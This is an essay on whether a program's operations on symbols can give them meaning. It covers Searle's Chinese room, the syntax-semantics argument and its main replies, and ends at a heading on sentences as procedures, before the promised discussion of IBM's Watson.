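# Can a program's operations on symbols give the symbols meaning? The argument and the case of IBM's Watson

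## What are syntax and semantics when a computer runs a program?

Syntax covers the forms of symbols and the rules that act on them by form alone, while semantics covers what the symbols mean or refer to. A digital computer works by syntax. Its circuits respond to the form of the symbols in its memory, and people read the results as sums, sentences or answers to questions. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such processing can by itself give the symbols meaning. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued in 1980 that it cannot. Some of his opponents hold that meaning lies in the operations a program performs. One argument for their view uses Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as evidence.

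Computationalism, the view that thinking is computation or that computation can produce it, underlies the dispute. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes it as the main paradigm in cognitive science today, though a contested one. Thoughts are about things, so if thinking is computation, computationalists must explain how manipulating symbols by their form connects with what the symbols are about.

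### Symbols, rules and form

In *Semantic engines* (1981), the philosopher John Haugeland compares a formal system to a game, defined by its tokens, its starting position and the moves that its rules allow. A symbol in such a system is a token of some type, and two tokens belong to the same type if the same rules apply to both. In a fancy chess set, every pawn may be a different figurine, but they are all pawns because they all move as pawns do. The computer scientist William Rapaport prefers the word "marker" because "symbol" tends to suggest that the thing stands for something (*What Did You Mean by That?*, 2002). Here, "symbol" is used without that implication.

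"Form" also covers more than visible shape. Haugeland compares two games. In peg solitaire, a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg jumped over. In the other game, the player has two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral, and moves dominoes between the baskets in certain groups of three. Although the games look unrelated, every position and legal move in one has a counterpart in the other, so they are formally the same game. Form is any difference the rules depend on, such as whether a hole contains a peg, which basket a domino is in or, in a computer, the voltage in a circuit.

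In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's standard statement, formal operations are those we can specify completely without mentioning truth, reference, meaning or any other semantic property, and they apply to symbols by something like their shape. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, admits that this is partly a metaphor, since nobody has a full list of the semantic properties to exclude. He illustrates the idea with a program by Terry Winograd that answered questions and followed orders, more or less in English, about a small world of blocks. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory to hold the data it would have held if they had. Every report about the blocks was false, and this made no difference to how the program ran.

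### Adding strokes without numbers

A very small formal system shows the same thing step by step. It has two symbols, "|" and "+", and two rules. (The spaces below are only for legibility.)

- Rule A: where a "+" has a "|" immediately to its right, swap the two.
- Rule B: where a "+" has nothing to its right, erase it.

If the starting string is "|| + |", the "+" has a stroke on its right, so Rule A applies, and the swap gives "||| +". Now nothing is to the right of the "+", so Rule A no longer applies, and Rule B erases the "+" to leave "|||". Neither rule applies to a string without a "+", so the process stops. A longer string such as "|| + ||" takes two swaps and one erasure to become "||||". Someone who had never learned to count could do all this correctly, and so could a simple machine.

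We read it as addition by supplying an interpretation, which assigns meanings or referents to the symbols. A row of *n* strokes names the number *n*, an empty place names zero, and "+" means that we add what is on its left to what is on its right. Rapaport (2010) describes the general case in his teaching notes, *Syntax & Semantics of Formal Systems*. An interpretation needs a domain of symbols, a second domain of things for them to stand for, and a structure-preserving mapping from the first to the second. In the stroke system the second domain is the whole numbers. The mapping preserves structure because what a compound string names depends only on what its parts name and how they are put together.

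Using this interpretation, we can prove that the rules never give a wrong answer. Suppose a string has *m* strokes on the left of the "+" and *n* on the right, so that it names *m* + *n*. Rule A turns it into a string that names (*m* + 1) + (*n* − 1), which is the same number. Rule B applies only when *n* is zero, and turns a name of *m* + 0 into a name of *m*. Every string in the sequence therefore names the same number, including the last, which is a plain row of strokes. The proof is about numbers, although the rules do not mention them. Rules defined over decimal numerals can likewise capture ordinary school addition, as Block and Rey (1998) note in *Mind, computational theories of*.

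The rules exclude some interpretations. If we read "+" as multiplication, "|| + |" names two, but the process turns it into "|||", which names three. It is disputed whether the rules can ever exclude all interpretations but one.

The example also shows the difference between meaning and reference, both of which semantics covers. Reference is the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for. On our reading, "|| + |" and "|||" both refer to the number three, but only the first describes it as a sum. Many philosophers count that as a difference in meaning.

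### How logicians keep form and meaning apart

Logicians built this separation into their methods well before electronic computers. Gottlob Frege's *Begriffsschrift* of 1879 set out deductive reasoning as a system of formulas and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that a logician can discuss the elements of such a language without invoking truth or reference, even with an intended interpretation in mind. If the logician chooses the rules well, applying them to premises that are true under that interpretation will produce conclusions that are also true under it.

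In the modern textbook procedure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) follows, the logician first lists the symbols and says which strings count as formulas, then states the rules of deduction, and only then gives an interpretation. An interpretation consists of a domain, which is the collection of things the language is about, and a function that assigns each name a member of the domain and each one-place predicate a set of members. A simple sentence "Pa" is true under the interpretation if the thing that "a" names belongs to the set assigned to "P".

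One rule of deduction lets us take a sentence such as "(Pa & Qa)" and write the part to the left of the "&", here "Pa", as a new line. We can apply the rule by looking at the brackets and the position of the "&". If the domain is the whole numbers, "a" names 7, "P" picks out the primes and "Q" the odd numbers, then the premise and the conclusion are both true. They are also both true if the domain is the planets of the solar system, "a" names Mars, "P" picks out the planets with moons and "Q" those smaller than the Earth. If "a" instead names Venus, which has no moon, the premise is false and the rule doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

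A system of rules is sound if no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion under any interpretation. Logicians prove soundness by checking each rule against the conditions under which sentences are true. An "&" sentence is true only if both of its parts are, so the rule just described cannot lead from a true sentence to a false one. If the same holds for every step, it holds for a chain of steps of any length. A procedure can therefore derive only true sentences from true premises without using their meanings.

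This result has two limits. Someone has to prove it from outside the system, with a proof that covers both the formulas and their interpretation. Soundness in this sense also holds for all interpretations at once, whether they take the symbols to be about planets or primes, so it doesn't help us decide which interpretation, if any, gives what the symbols are really about.

### Why form seemed to be enough

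A computer, in Haugeland's account, is an automatic formal system, a physical device that makes the moves of the game without a player. If it starts from true sentences and its rules are sound, meaning that they preserve truth, it will produce only truths, even though it only follows rules about form. This makes the hope behind artificial intelligence easy to understand. Haugeland's motto for the idea was that if "you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself."

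The idea was even more attractive for psychology. Good reasoning depends on what one's thoughts mean, so it seemed that something in the head must understand the thoughts to apply the rules of reason to them. But that would be a little person inside the head, whose own thinking would also need explaining. A machine with well-chosen rules appeared to avoid this problem, because its steps could fit the meanings of its symbols without anything inside it understanding them. Haugeland used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "semantic engine" for such a machine with a suitable interpretation. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Dennett holds that semantic engines are impossible, though syntactic engines can approximate them quite well.

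Haugeland stated the motto only for an *interpreted* system with true axioms and truth-preserving rules. Even in mathematics, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, no consistent formalization of arithmetic has all the truths of arithmetic among its theorems. Outside mathematics and logic, truth is not the only thing that matters. If we ask a system for the capital of Illinois, the false answer "Chicago" makes more sense than the true statement that two and seven make nine. To interpret a conversing machine successfully, we need its outputs to be relevant, reasonable and properly connected with its surroundings. Haugeland had no rule that would guarantee this, and he thought it one of the deepest problems facing cognitive science.

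According to the motto, the symbols will behave properly under a meaning they already have. Neither the motto nor soundness explains how they get that meaning, and Searle uses this further gap in his argument.

Some philosophers dispute that computation comes first and meaning second. Colombo describes "semantic" accounts, on which what a physical system's states represent partly determines which computational states they are, so a device with no representations does not compute. Rival "mechanistic" accounts define computing by how a device's parts are organized to manipulate its physical properties step by step. Logicians build systems in the textbook order, setting the rules first and interpreting the symbols afterwards, but philosophers need a further argument to show that this order also describes a working machine or a brain.

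### Two senses of "semantics"

By the semantics of an instruction, programmers usually mean what the instruction makes the machine do, which is called operational semantics. The simplest case is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealized computer of 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Its machine table fully specifies its operational semantics by listing, for each combination of internal state and scanned symbol, the operation the machine performs and the state it enters next.

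What a symbol is about is separate from its operational semantics. The same ADD instruction may sum wages in a payroll program and millimetres of rain in a weather program. Its operational semantics is the same in both, because it does the same thing to the contents of the memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that some characters in a program work as switches, which turn a pixel red or shift the gears of a car. Such a character has an operational semantics but need not refer to anything.

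Haugeland later went further than most philosophers, arguing that we can make sense of a processor as executing a program only if we take it to respond to the program's commands as meaningful. But he treated the data separately. They could have a semantics in a wider system that includes representations of outside objects produced by sensors. So even if we accept his view of the commands, it doesn't follow that the data refer to wages or rain. An argument that moves from "the machine executes ADD correctly, so ADD has a meaning for it" to "so its numerals mean sums of money" uses "meaning" in two senses and needs another premise to connect them. Below, "semantics" without an adjective means what symbols mean or refer to.

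### Four questions about one symbol

Suppose a computer's memory holds a symbol that its users read as "kiwi", the bird. According to internalist theories, the symbol's meaning is determined by its connections with other states of the same system, such as those the users read as "bird" and "flightless". Externalist theories are based instead on a suitable causal connection with actual kiwis, and some theories combine the two.

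Whether the meaning depends on an outside interpreter is a separate question. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, which is derived if it depends on an interpreter and original if it does not. Ink on a page is the usual example of derived intentionality, since it is about something only if someone interprets it that way. Searle held that the states of computers also have derived intentionality and that only minds have the original kind, while Dennett held that all intentionality is derived, including ours. Others think the right causal history is enough to make something about an object, without any interpreter. On this view, a photograph of Turing is of Turing even if everyone who looks at it mistakes him for someone else.

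The photograph, however, understands nothing. So a symbol inside a system might be about something, independently of any interpreter, without the system understanding it. Whether the system understands the symbol is a separate question, and whether it is conscious of the symbol's meaning is another. One can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and one can imagine a robot that is about as aware as a dog but has no grasp of language.

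Searle deliberately tied some of these questions together. He held that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. Dennett objected that Searle had confused the claim that syntax cannot yield semantics with the claim that it cannot yield *consciousness of* semantics. If Dennett is right, showing that a machine has no conscious experience would not settle whether its symbols mean anything.

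## Why did Searle conclude that handling symbols cannot produce meaning?

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University built in the late 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would say that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer because they stored a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers inferred that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories.

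Searle (1980) rejected both claims in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He called the position behind them strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program has a mind and understands in the same sense as a person. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, which uses computers only as a tool for studying the mind. His argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work. He thought it applied equally to Winograd's blocks program and to any other computer simulation of thought.

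### The Chinese room

Searle suggested testing a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if our own minds worked as the theory says. He knew no Chinese, so he imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. Someone gives him a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. Over time, the programmers get so good at writing the rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

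In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle tells a simpler version with a single rule book and baskets of symbols, and matches the parts of the room to those of a computer. The scratch paper in the table comes from the 1980 article.

| In the room | In a computer |
|---|---|
| The person | The computer itself, or more exactly its central processing unit |
| The rule book in English | The program |
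| The authors of the rule book | The programmers |
| The baskets of Chinese symbols | The database |
| The scratch paper | The working memory |
| The symbols that people hand in | The input ("questions") |
| The symbols that the person hands out | The output ("answers") |

In the 1980 version, the people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which Searle answers as any English speaker would. From outside, the two sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English words. In the Chinese case, he has everything a computer running the program would have and understands nothing, so he concluded that the computer would understand nothing either. He allowed that understanding comes in degrees, citing his own French and German, but he put the computer's at zero.

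Searle concluded that no machine thinks *just because* it runs a certain program. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, and he left open whether people could build a thinking machine out of silicon.

### The argument from syntax and semantics

Searle returned to the subject in November 1984 in a BBC radio lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*. In the printed version, *Can Computers Think?*, he also gave an argument whose premises don't mention the room. In the order that he used in 1990, it runs:

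1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds.

Searle's 1984 list also includes the premise that brains cause minds. He used it to argue that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, but his conclusion about programs doesn't depend on it.

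Searle held that programs are syntactic by definition, since we specify a program by saying what to do with symbols of certain forms. He thought it obvious that minds have contents. When he thinks about Kansas City, for example, his thought is about Kansas City. He called the remaining premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, a conceptual truth. Because the argument depends only on what a program is, he held that faster computers and more sophisticated programs would not affect it.

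*Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, by the philosopher Andrew Melnyk (1996), gives the most careful reconstruction of what Searle's short premises commit him to. Take thinking about Vienna as an example. According to strong AI, there is a program such that anything running it, in any possible circumstances, is thinking about Vienna. Under a typical rule in a program, a machine in state S1 that receives input I1 goes into state S2 and gives output O1. On the account that Melnyk attributes to Searle, a machine's physical states have to meet only two conditions for it to run the program. We must be able to pair them one to one with the states in the rules, and they must follow one another as the rules require, including in cases where the input had been different.

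On this account, programming a machine determines only how its states relate to one another. Melnyk uses "syntax" to mean such relations among symbols. If no such relations can guarantee that any symbol has meaning, then no program can guarantee a thought about Vienna.

Since Searle offered no argument that syntax is insufficient for semantics, Melnyk supplied one. We could teach someone which strings are words of Russian and how they combine into sentences without teaching the meaning of a single word. The student would have to trust us that this was a language at all. But this example concerns only what the student knows. The syntactic facts might fix the meanings even if the student can't work them out. Melnyk therefore added an example from logic in which, as with the primes and the planets above, the meanings themselves can change while the rules stay the same.

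The logic example is better evidence than the Russian one, but it concerns letters on paper, whose meanings logicians assign. It doesn't show whether the states of a working machine, each of which causes the next, are equally open to any interpretation.

### Can one room support a general claim?

Searle described the relation between the room and this premise in different ways. In 1984 he wrote that the room reminds us of something we knew all along. In 1990 he listed the premise as the point that the room had "demonstrated", but added that at one level it was true by definition. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says that the room argument rests on the premise, which he calls a simple logical truth.

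If Searle's premise is a logical truth, the Chinese room only illustrates it, and objections to the room don't refute it. But if it is a logical truth, people who understand the words should agree to it, and some don't. Searle once asked in print, "Does anyone actually deny this point, I mean straight out?" Rapaport (2017) quotes the question and answers that he does deny it. If the premise instead depends on the room for support, it is only as secure as our judgment that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

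One case can refute a general claim. According to strong AI, *every* system that runs the right program understands, so one system that runs a program without understanding would show that it was not the right program. Searle covers all programs by letting the rule book vary. Whatever program anyone proposes, he can imagine himself carrying it out by hand and still not knowing what the symbols mean. This is a method for building a counterexample to any program, which is a legitimate way to reach a general conclusion.

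The method works only if nothing in the room understands Chinese, whichever rule book is used. The story makes this obvious only for the *person*. We have to judge the rest by imagining the scene, and it is easy to imagine the wrong one. We may picture a man leafing through a book of two thousand pages and passing out a few characters every several minutes. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel estimates that to match how a current language model handles a complex exchange, the man would have to work for tens of thousands of lifetimes without a mistake. He could instead use a lookup table, which pairs every possible input with an output. With three thousand characters to choose from, and one character of input a second for five minutes, the number of pages would have about a thousand digits, far more pages than there are atoms in the observable universe. Schwitzgebel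 argues that our intuitions come from familiar cases and that we need an argument before we extend them to this one, but he doesn't infer that such a room would understand.

Searle could answer that size doesn't matter because more symbols are still only symbols. But that answer assumes that handling symbols cannot produce meaning, which is the premise the Chinese room was supposed to support.

### The whole system, and the man who memorizes it

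The most common reply to Searle, called the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even if the person in the room doesn't. The person does the job of a central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out instructions. He is one component of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

Searle found it hard to believe that just adding some bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce a system that does. He also argued that the man could memorize the rule book and the stored symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Since the system would contain nothing that isn't in him, Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

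But a part of someone can do things that the person can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of modules in our brains that may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one if asked. Similarly, something inside the man might understand Chinese even though the man does not.

Searle had foreseen a version of this, in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" comes before "squoggle-squoggle". He accused his opponents of insisting without argument that the Chinese subsystem understands. But they dispute his description of what that subsystem knows, and he gives no independent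 argument for it either.

The lack of an argument hurts Searle more, because he was trying to prove something. His conclusion requires that nothing in the system understands, and a critic can block it by showing that he hasn't established this, without proving that the system does understand. Anyone who wants to establish strong AI does need to prove that the system understands, and good answers in Chinese won't be enough, because Searle designed the room to make us doubt that good answers prove understanding.

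He also argued that the systems reply would lead to absurd results. We can describe a stomach as processing information and running any number of programs, so if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things. Defenders can answer that not just any program will do, and that stomachs don't run the program for conversing in Chinese. That is a fair answer, but they still have to explain why that program would produce understanding when others don't.

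### A second mind in the same head

Other critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese and don't claim that the whole system does. Their "virtual mind" reply, which Marvin Minsky and others suggested as soon as Searle's article appeared, is that running the program may create another mind, distinct from both the man and the physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to characters in a video game, since one console can run both a clever character and a stupid one, each distinct from the console.

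The philosopher David Cole developed the idea by asking what the conversation would be like. Schank's programs answered a few questions about a man in a restaurant, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers wouldn't be true of Searle or draw on his memories or opinions. So if running the program creates someone who understands the questions, that someone isn't Searle, and asking Searle whether he understands Chinese won't tell us whether anyone does. Cole also imagined one program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, giving a different life story in each language and denying in each that it knows the other. No single mind could fit both sets of answers, so they would suggest two minds, neither of them Searle's.

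This shows only who would be doing the understanding if there were any. A novelist can give two characters separate memories and languages, and neither character understands anything. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin concluded only that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at the same time. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist sympathetic to Searle, finds the idea very implausible. He imagines a room the size of India, with the whole population doing the processing, and can't believe that carrying out the steps would produce a disembodied understanding that doesn't affect the people's own awareness. But his objection is again a judgment based on how the scene strikes us.

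David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), tries to break the deadlock with a series of intermediate cases. The neurons in a native Chinese speaker's brain are replaced, one at a time, with tiny demons. Each demon receives the signals its neuron would have received and sends the signals the neuron would have sent. Once all the neurons have been replaced, the demons are gradually merged, with one demon doing the work of two neighbours and noting the state of each on a slip of paper. Eventually a single demon moves around the skull, updating billions of slips. This is the Chinese room running a program that copies a brain neuron by neuron, and the pattern of causes and effects is the same as it was at the start. Chalmers calls the demon a "causal facilitator" and considers its presence distracting and its own knowledge irrelevant. On his account, if the man in the room memorizes everything,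 there are two minds in one physical space.

Chalmers thinks that conscious experience would survive all these changes, because otherwise it would have to fade at some stage while the speaker's organization and behaviour stayed exactly the same. His argument is about experience, and he sets aside its connection with meaning. In 1980 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had described a similar case that does concern meaning, in which chips replace neurons. On Searle's view, the speaker would keep talking just as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Most people will find that strange, but Searle could accept it. If he doesn't, he has to grant that a program can create understanding, and one such program is enough to defeat his general claim, even if Schank's programs could never do so.

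### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle's 1990 article in the same issue of *Scientific American*. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), they agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but deny that he knows syntax can't be sufficient for semantics. They argue that classical AI research rests on the hypothesis that the right arrangement of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, will produce understanding, so Searle, by taking the opposite as a premise, assumes that the research will fail. They say this premise already contains 90 percent of his conclusion.

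They illustrate this with an argument of the same form from the history of physics. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic might have objected that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not sufficient for luminance. The critic might then ask us to imagine a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room is pitch-black.

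We now know that Maxwell was right. The man does produce electromagnetic waves, but he moves the magnet too slowly by a factor of about a million billion, so the waves are far too long and weak to see. In the 1860s, Maxwell could not have made this sound convincing. He could only have replied that his critic was assuming the point at issue, that the dark room was no evidence either way, and that the question needed further research. The Churchlands recommend the same reply to Searle.

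Searle answered that the two cases differ because the theory of light is a causal theory, and electromagnetic radiation has physical effects for researchers to discover. Symbols as such have no physical powers. The only relevant properties of a 0 or a 1 are its abstract computational ones, which we already know. He added that if the Churchlands mean something abstract and mathematical by "syntax", it has no powers, and the comparison with light fails. If they mean the physics of the machine that runs the program, the comparison may hold, but it doesn't support strong AI, according to which the physical medium doesn't matter.

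The Churchlands doubted that classical AI would succeed, because its machines were unlike brains, and they had more hope for networks of simple units that work in parallel. Searle thought such networks would make no difference. He imagined a gym full of English speakers, each doing the work of one unit in a network, and pointed out that a single man with a rule book can compute anything the gym can. He was right about the results of the computation, but this matters for meaning only if meaning depends on which function a system computes and not on how its parts interact, and the Churchlands had no reason to accept that.

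Searle's more important reply is a dilemma that divides everything about a running computer into abstract mathematics and the physics of a particular medium. In the same passage, however, he mentions that symbols in any medium have the power to cause the program's next step when the machine is running.

### Is a running program only syntax?

A printed program on a shelf does nothing. Dennett made much the same point in a 1987 passage that Melnyk quotes, saying that without some details of how a machine embodies it, a program is "just a pattern of marks as inert as wallpaper." If this is what Searle meant by a program, then programs are syntactic and don't suffice for minds, but nobody in the dispute thinks otherwise, since supporters of strong AI make their claim about running programs.

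Chalmers illustrates this with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so by Searle's reasoning, carrying out a recipe isn't sufficient for a cake. This is a mistake because the premise is about the recipe, while the conclusion is about what happens when somebody follows it. Likewise, the premise in Searle's argument is about programs, but the conclusion has to be about machines that run them.

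Running a program adds causal connections that a written record of its steps lacks. Chalmers argues in *On Implementing a Computation* that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. In the stroke system described earlier, we can record every step by writing "|| + |" on paper, with "||| +" below it and "|||" below that, but no line causes the next one. In a machine that runs the two rules, the state corresponding to the first string causes the state corresponding to the second, and a different starting string would have led the machine through different states.

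Searle can still reply that a program, unlike a recipe, lists no ingredients. Cakes get their crumbliness from flour and butter, so following the recipe with sawdust would not produce a cake. As Searle understands strong AI, however, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills must have a mind if it runs the right program. On that view, whatever gives the symbols their meaning must be something the beer cans share with silicon chips, and all they need to share is the pattern in which one state causes another. Searle can insist that this pattern is not enough. A computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and a simulation of digestion digests no pizza, although each may reproduce the pattern of causes in the original.

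Chalmers agrees about storms and digestion, but points out that simulating some things does produce them. If a system contains a causal loop, in which a change eventually affects the place where it began, then a simulation that reproduces the system's causal organization also contains a causal loop. Whether simulating a thing produces the thing itself depends on whether its nature lies wholly in how its parts affect one another. This is true of a loop but not of a storm, which also needs wind and water. To know whether a simulation of someone who understands Chinese would mean anything by its words, we would first have to know whether meaning is like a loop or like a storm in this respect. Neither Searle's premises nor the recipe parody settles that question.

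Melnyk's reconstruction is therefore harder to answer than the version that Chalmers parodies. It concerns running machines from the start, and it allows for their states causing one another. Its further premises are that these relations hold only among the machine's own states, and that no such relations guarantee meaning. If we accept these premises, pointing out that the machine is physical doesn't help. But we have seen little support for the second premise when the relations are causal. The Russian lesson and the logician's letters are examples of uninterpreted signs, and neither involves a process that runs by itself.

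Melnyk himself objects to Searle's account of what a program is. He sees no reason why running a program should be only a matter of how a machine's states relate to one another. We could also require, for example, that certain input states depend on red objects in the world, or on round ones. Running such a program would involve more than syntax, and Searle's argument wouldn't apply to it. Melnyk suspects that Searle took the narrower account from Turing, but finds no sign of it in Turing's papers of 1936 and 1950. He claims only that Searle gave no good reason to exclude the broader account, not that it is the only correct one.

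This may rescue strong AI as Melnyk defines it, but it is less help to anyone who thinks that operations on symbols are enough on their own. On his account, part of the meaning would come from the machine's connection with red objects, as in the "robot reply", whose supporters put the computer in a body with cameras and limbs. Melnyk thinks Searle is right that no program guarantees a mind, if we understand programs as Searle did. That conclusion depends on the claim that relations among a machine's own states can never be enough, which Melnyk finds very plausible and Rapaport denies.

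Searle's argument therefore leaves his opponents with a challenge. If running a program can by itself make a symbol mean "hamburger", they should be able to say which facts about the running program do this, and why those facts make it mean "hamburger" and not something else. It is not enough that the program answers questions well, or that computers are physical, since stomachs are physical too. But Searle did not prove that nobody can meet the challenge. To do so, he needed to show that no pattern of causes inside a machine could amount to meaning, and neither the Chinese room nor his numbered premises show this.

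## Could the meaning lie in the operations and not in the symbols?

If something about a running program gives its symbols meaning, the obvious candidate is what the program does with them. On this "operations view", a symbol in memory means nothing until a program adds it, compares it or acts on it. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out several versions of the idea in the 1970s and 1980s.

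### A zero in memory

A contributor to *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death*, a thread about computationalism on the Straight Dope message board, considers a program that writes a 0 into memory. The 0 could mean zero, false, black, success, the end of a sentence or many other things. "A zero on its own is utterly meaningless," the contributor writes, but it is completely meaningful to anything that interprets it in a specific way.

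Suppose that the byte at address 5012 consists of eight zeros, and that a program has copied it into a variable called b. Here are four things the program might do next:

```
total = total + b
if b then ring the bell
set the brightness of the pixel to b
while b is not 0: print character b, then load the next byte into b
```

The byte is the same in every case, and only the operations differ. The addition leaves the total unchanged, as adding nothing should. The bell stays silent, because in many programming languages a condition that comes out as 0 counts as false. The pixel goes black. The printing loop stops before printing anything, which is what we want if the 0 marks the end of a text, as it does in C. Many operating systems also use 0 as a program's report that it finished without errors, so a 0 that counts as "false" in one place can count as "success" in another.

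The programmer's intention doesn't seem to settle what a symbol means. A teacher's program might store a 0 for any pupil who has not yet taken the test. If another part of the program averages the scores, the average will be too low, because the program adds these zeros like any others. The programmer meant "no score yet", but the 0 works as a score of zero. We call this a bug, which shows that we still care what the 0 was supposed to mean, but the machine's behaviour depends only on how the program uses the 0.

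The operations supply more of the meaning for some of these zeros than for others. In this program, the end marker is just the byte at which the loop stops, so the operations seem to supply its whole meaning. To count as the number zero, the byte must behave correctly in addition, multiplication and comparison, and a program can make it do so. Whether the byte means "black" depends on the equipment, since a printer that takes it as an amount of ink would leave the paper white. If the 0 in the second line is supposed to record that a particular door is not open, nothing in that line connects it to that door.

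### Three claims

The operations view therefore covers at least three claims. The weakest is that operations determine what a program's instructions do, which is their operational semantics. A stronger claim is that operations also determine the role of the data within the program, as they do for the end marker. The strongest is that operations determine what the data refer to in the world, so that a byte could stand for a particular door because of what the program does with it.

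In the same thread, a defender of the view says that computational processes impute semantics to symbols, and an opponent replies that this is "hugely controversial" and needs an argument. Another participant asks a more useful question about a car simulation they had written, which used only two bytes. If we ignore what the author intended, do the operations on those bytes connect them with cars? If they do connect them with something, why cars and not something else? A programmer could keep adding bytes for the car's position and shape, and operations for its movement, but the participant can't see at what point the program would become about a car.

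Each addition gives the bytes a richer role. We would need a further argument to show that a rich enough role amounts to reference.

### Carrying out an instruction

The claim about instructions has the most support. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1975), two founders of artificial intelligence, made the ability to follow instructions part of their definition of a "physical symbol system". Such a system is a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, which combine into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Some expressions designate processes, and Newell and Simon say the machine can "interpret" such an expression if it can carry out the process when given the expression. This is how programmers use the word, and it doesn't involve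 anyone assigning meanings from outside.

They added several requirements. For example, every process the machine can perform must have an expression that designates it, and an expression must last until something changes or deletes it. They hypothesized that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false, so they didn't think the definition by itself proved anything about minds.

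Haugeland's claim that a processor must respond to its commands as meaningful goes further than this definition. We can see the reason for this claim when a processor makes a mistake. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a table in its circuits lacked a few entries. The current flowed exactly as the circuits required, so we can say that the chip divided wrongly only because the instruction meant "divide". If we describe the chip purely in terms of voltages, we can't distinguish executing an instruction from failing to execute it.

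This is a good argument that instructions have meanings. It is less clear that they have them independently of us, since Intel's engineers set the standard that the Pentium failed to meet. If the engineers had wanted those odd results, the same circuits would have been working correctly. The meaning of the instruction could therefore be derived, like the meaning of ink on a page. As Haugeland accepted, the argument also doesn't extend to the data, which here are the numbers that the chip divides. Those numbers might be prices or distances.

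The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden reached a similar position from a detail of Searle's story. In *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988), she points out that the man in the room has to understand English to follow the rule book. So the story does contain some understanding, though of the instructions and not of the Chinese. The counterpart in a computer is that a program makes things happen when a suitable machine runs it. Boden argues that these built-in consequences give any program a "toehold in semantics". She calls this semantics causal and not denotational, meaning that it concerns what symbols bring about and not what they refer to.

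Searle could answer that a light switch also has consequences, and nobody thinks they give it a toehold in semantics. Boden's supporters can reply that a program, unlike a light switch, has parts that combine systematically. The same instruction contributes to different results depending on what surrounds it, much as a word contributes to different sentences. This makes a program more like a language, but it doesn't show that the program's data refer to anything, and Boden doesn't claim that they do when she speaks of a toehold.

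Even a person who fully understands the instructions may not understand the data. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, recalls having to teach a spreadsheet program he had never used. An assistant told him to enter a number in each of two cells, then put a formula in a third cell by clicking on the first two. He did this with no idea that it had anything to do with addition. He asks whether he was adding the two numbers, and leaves the question open. He understood each step far better than a processor does, but still didn't know what the steps were for.

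### A sentence as a procedure

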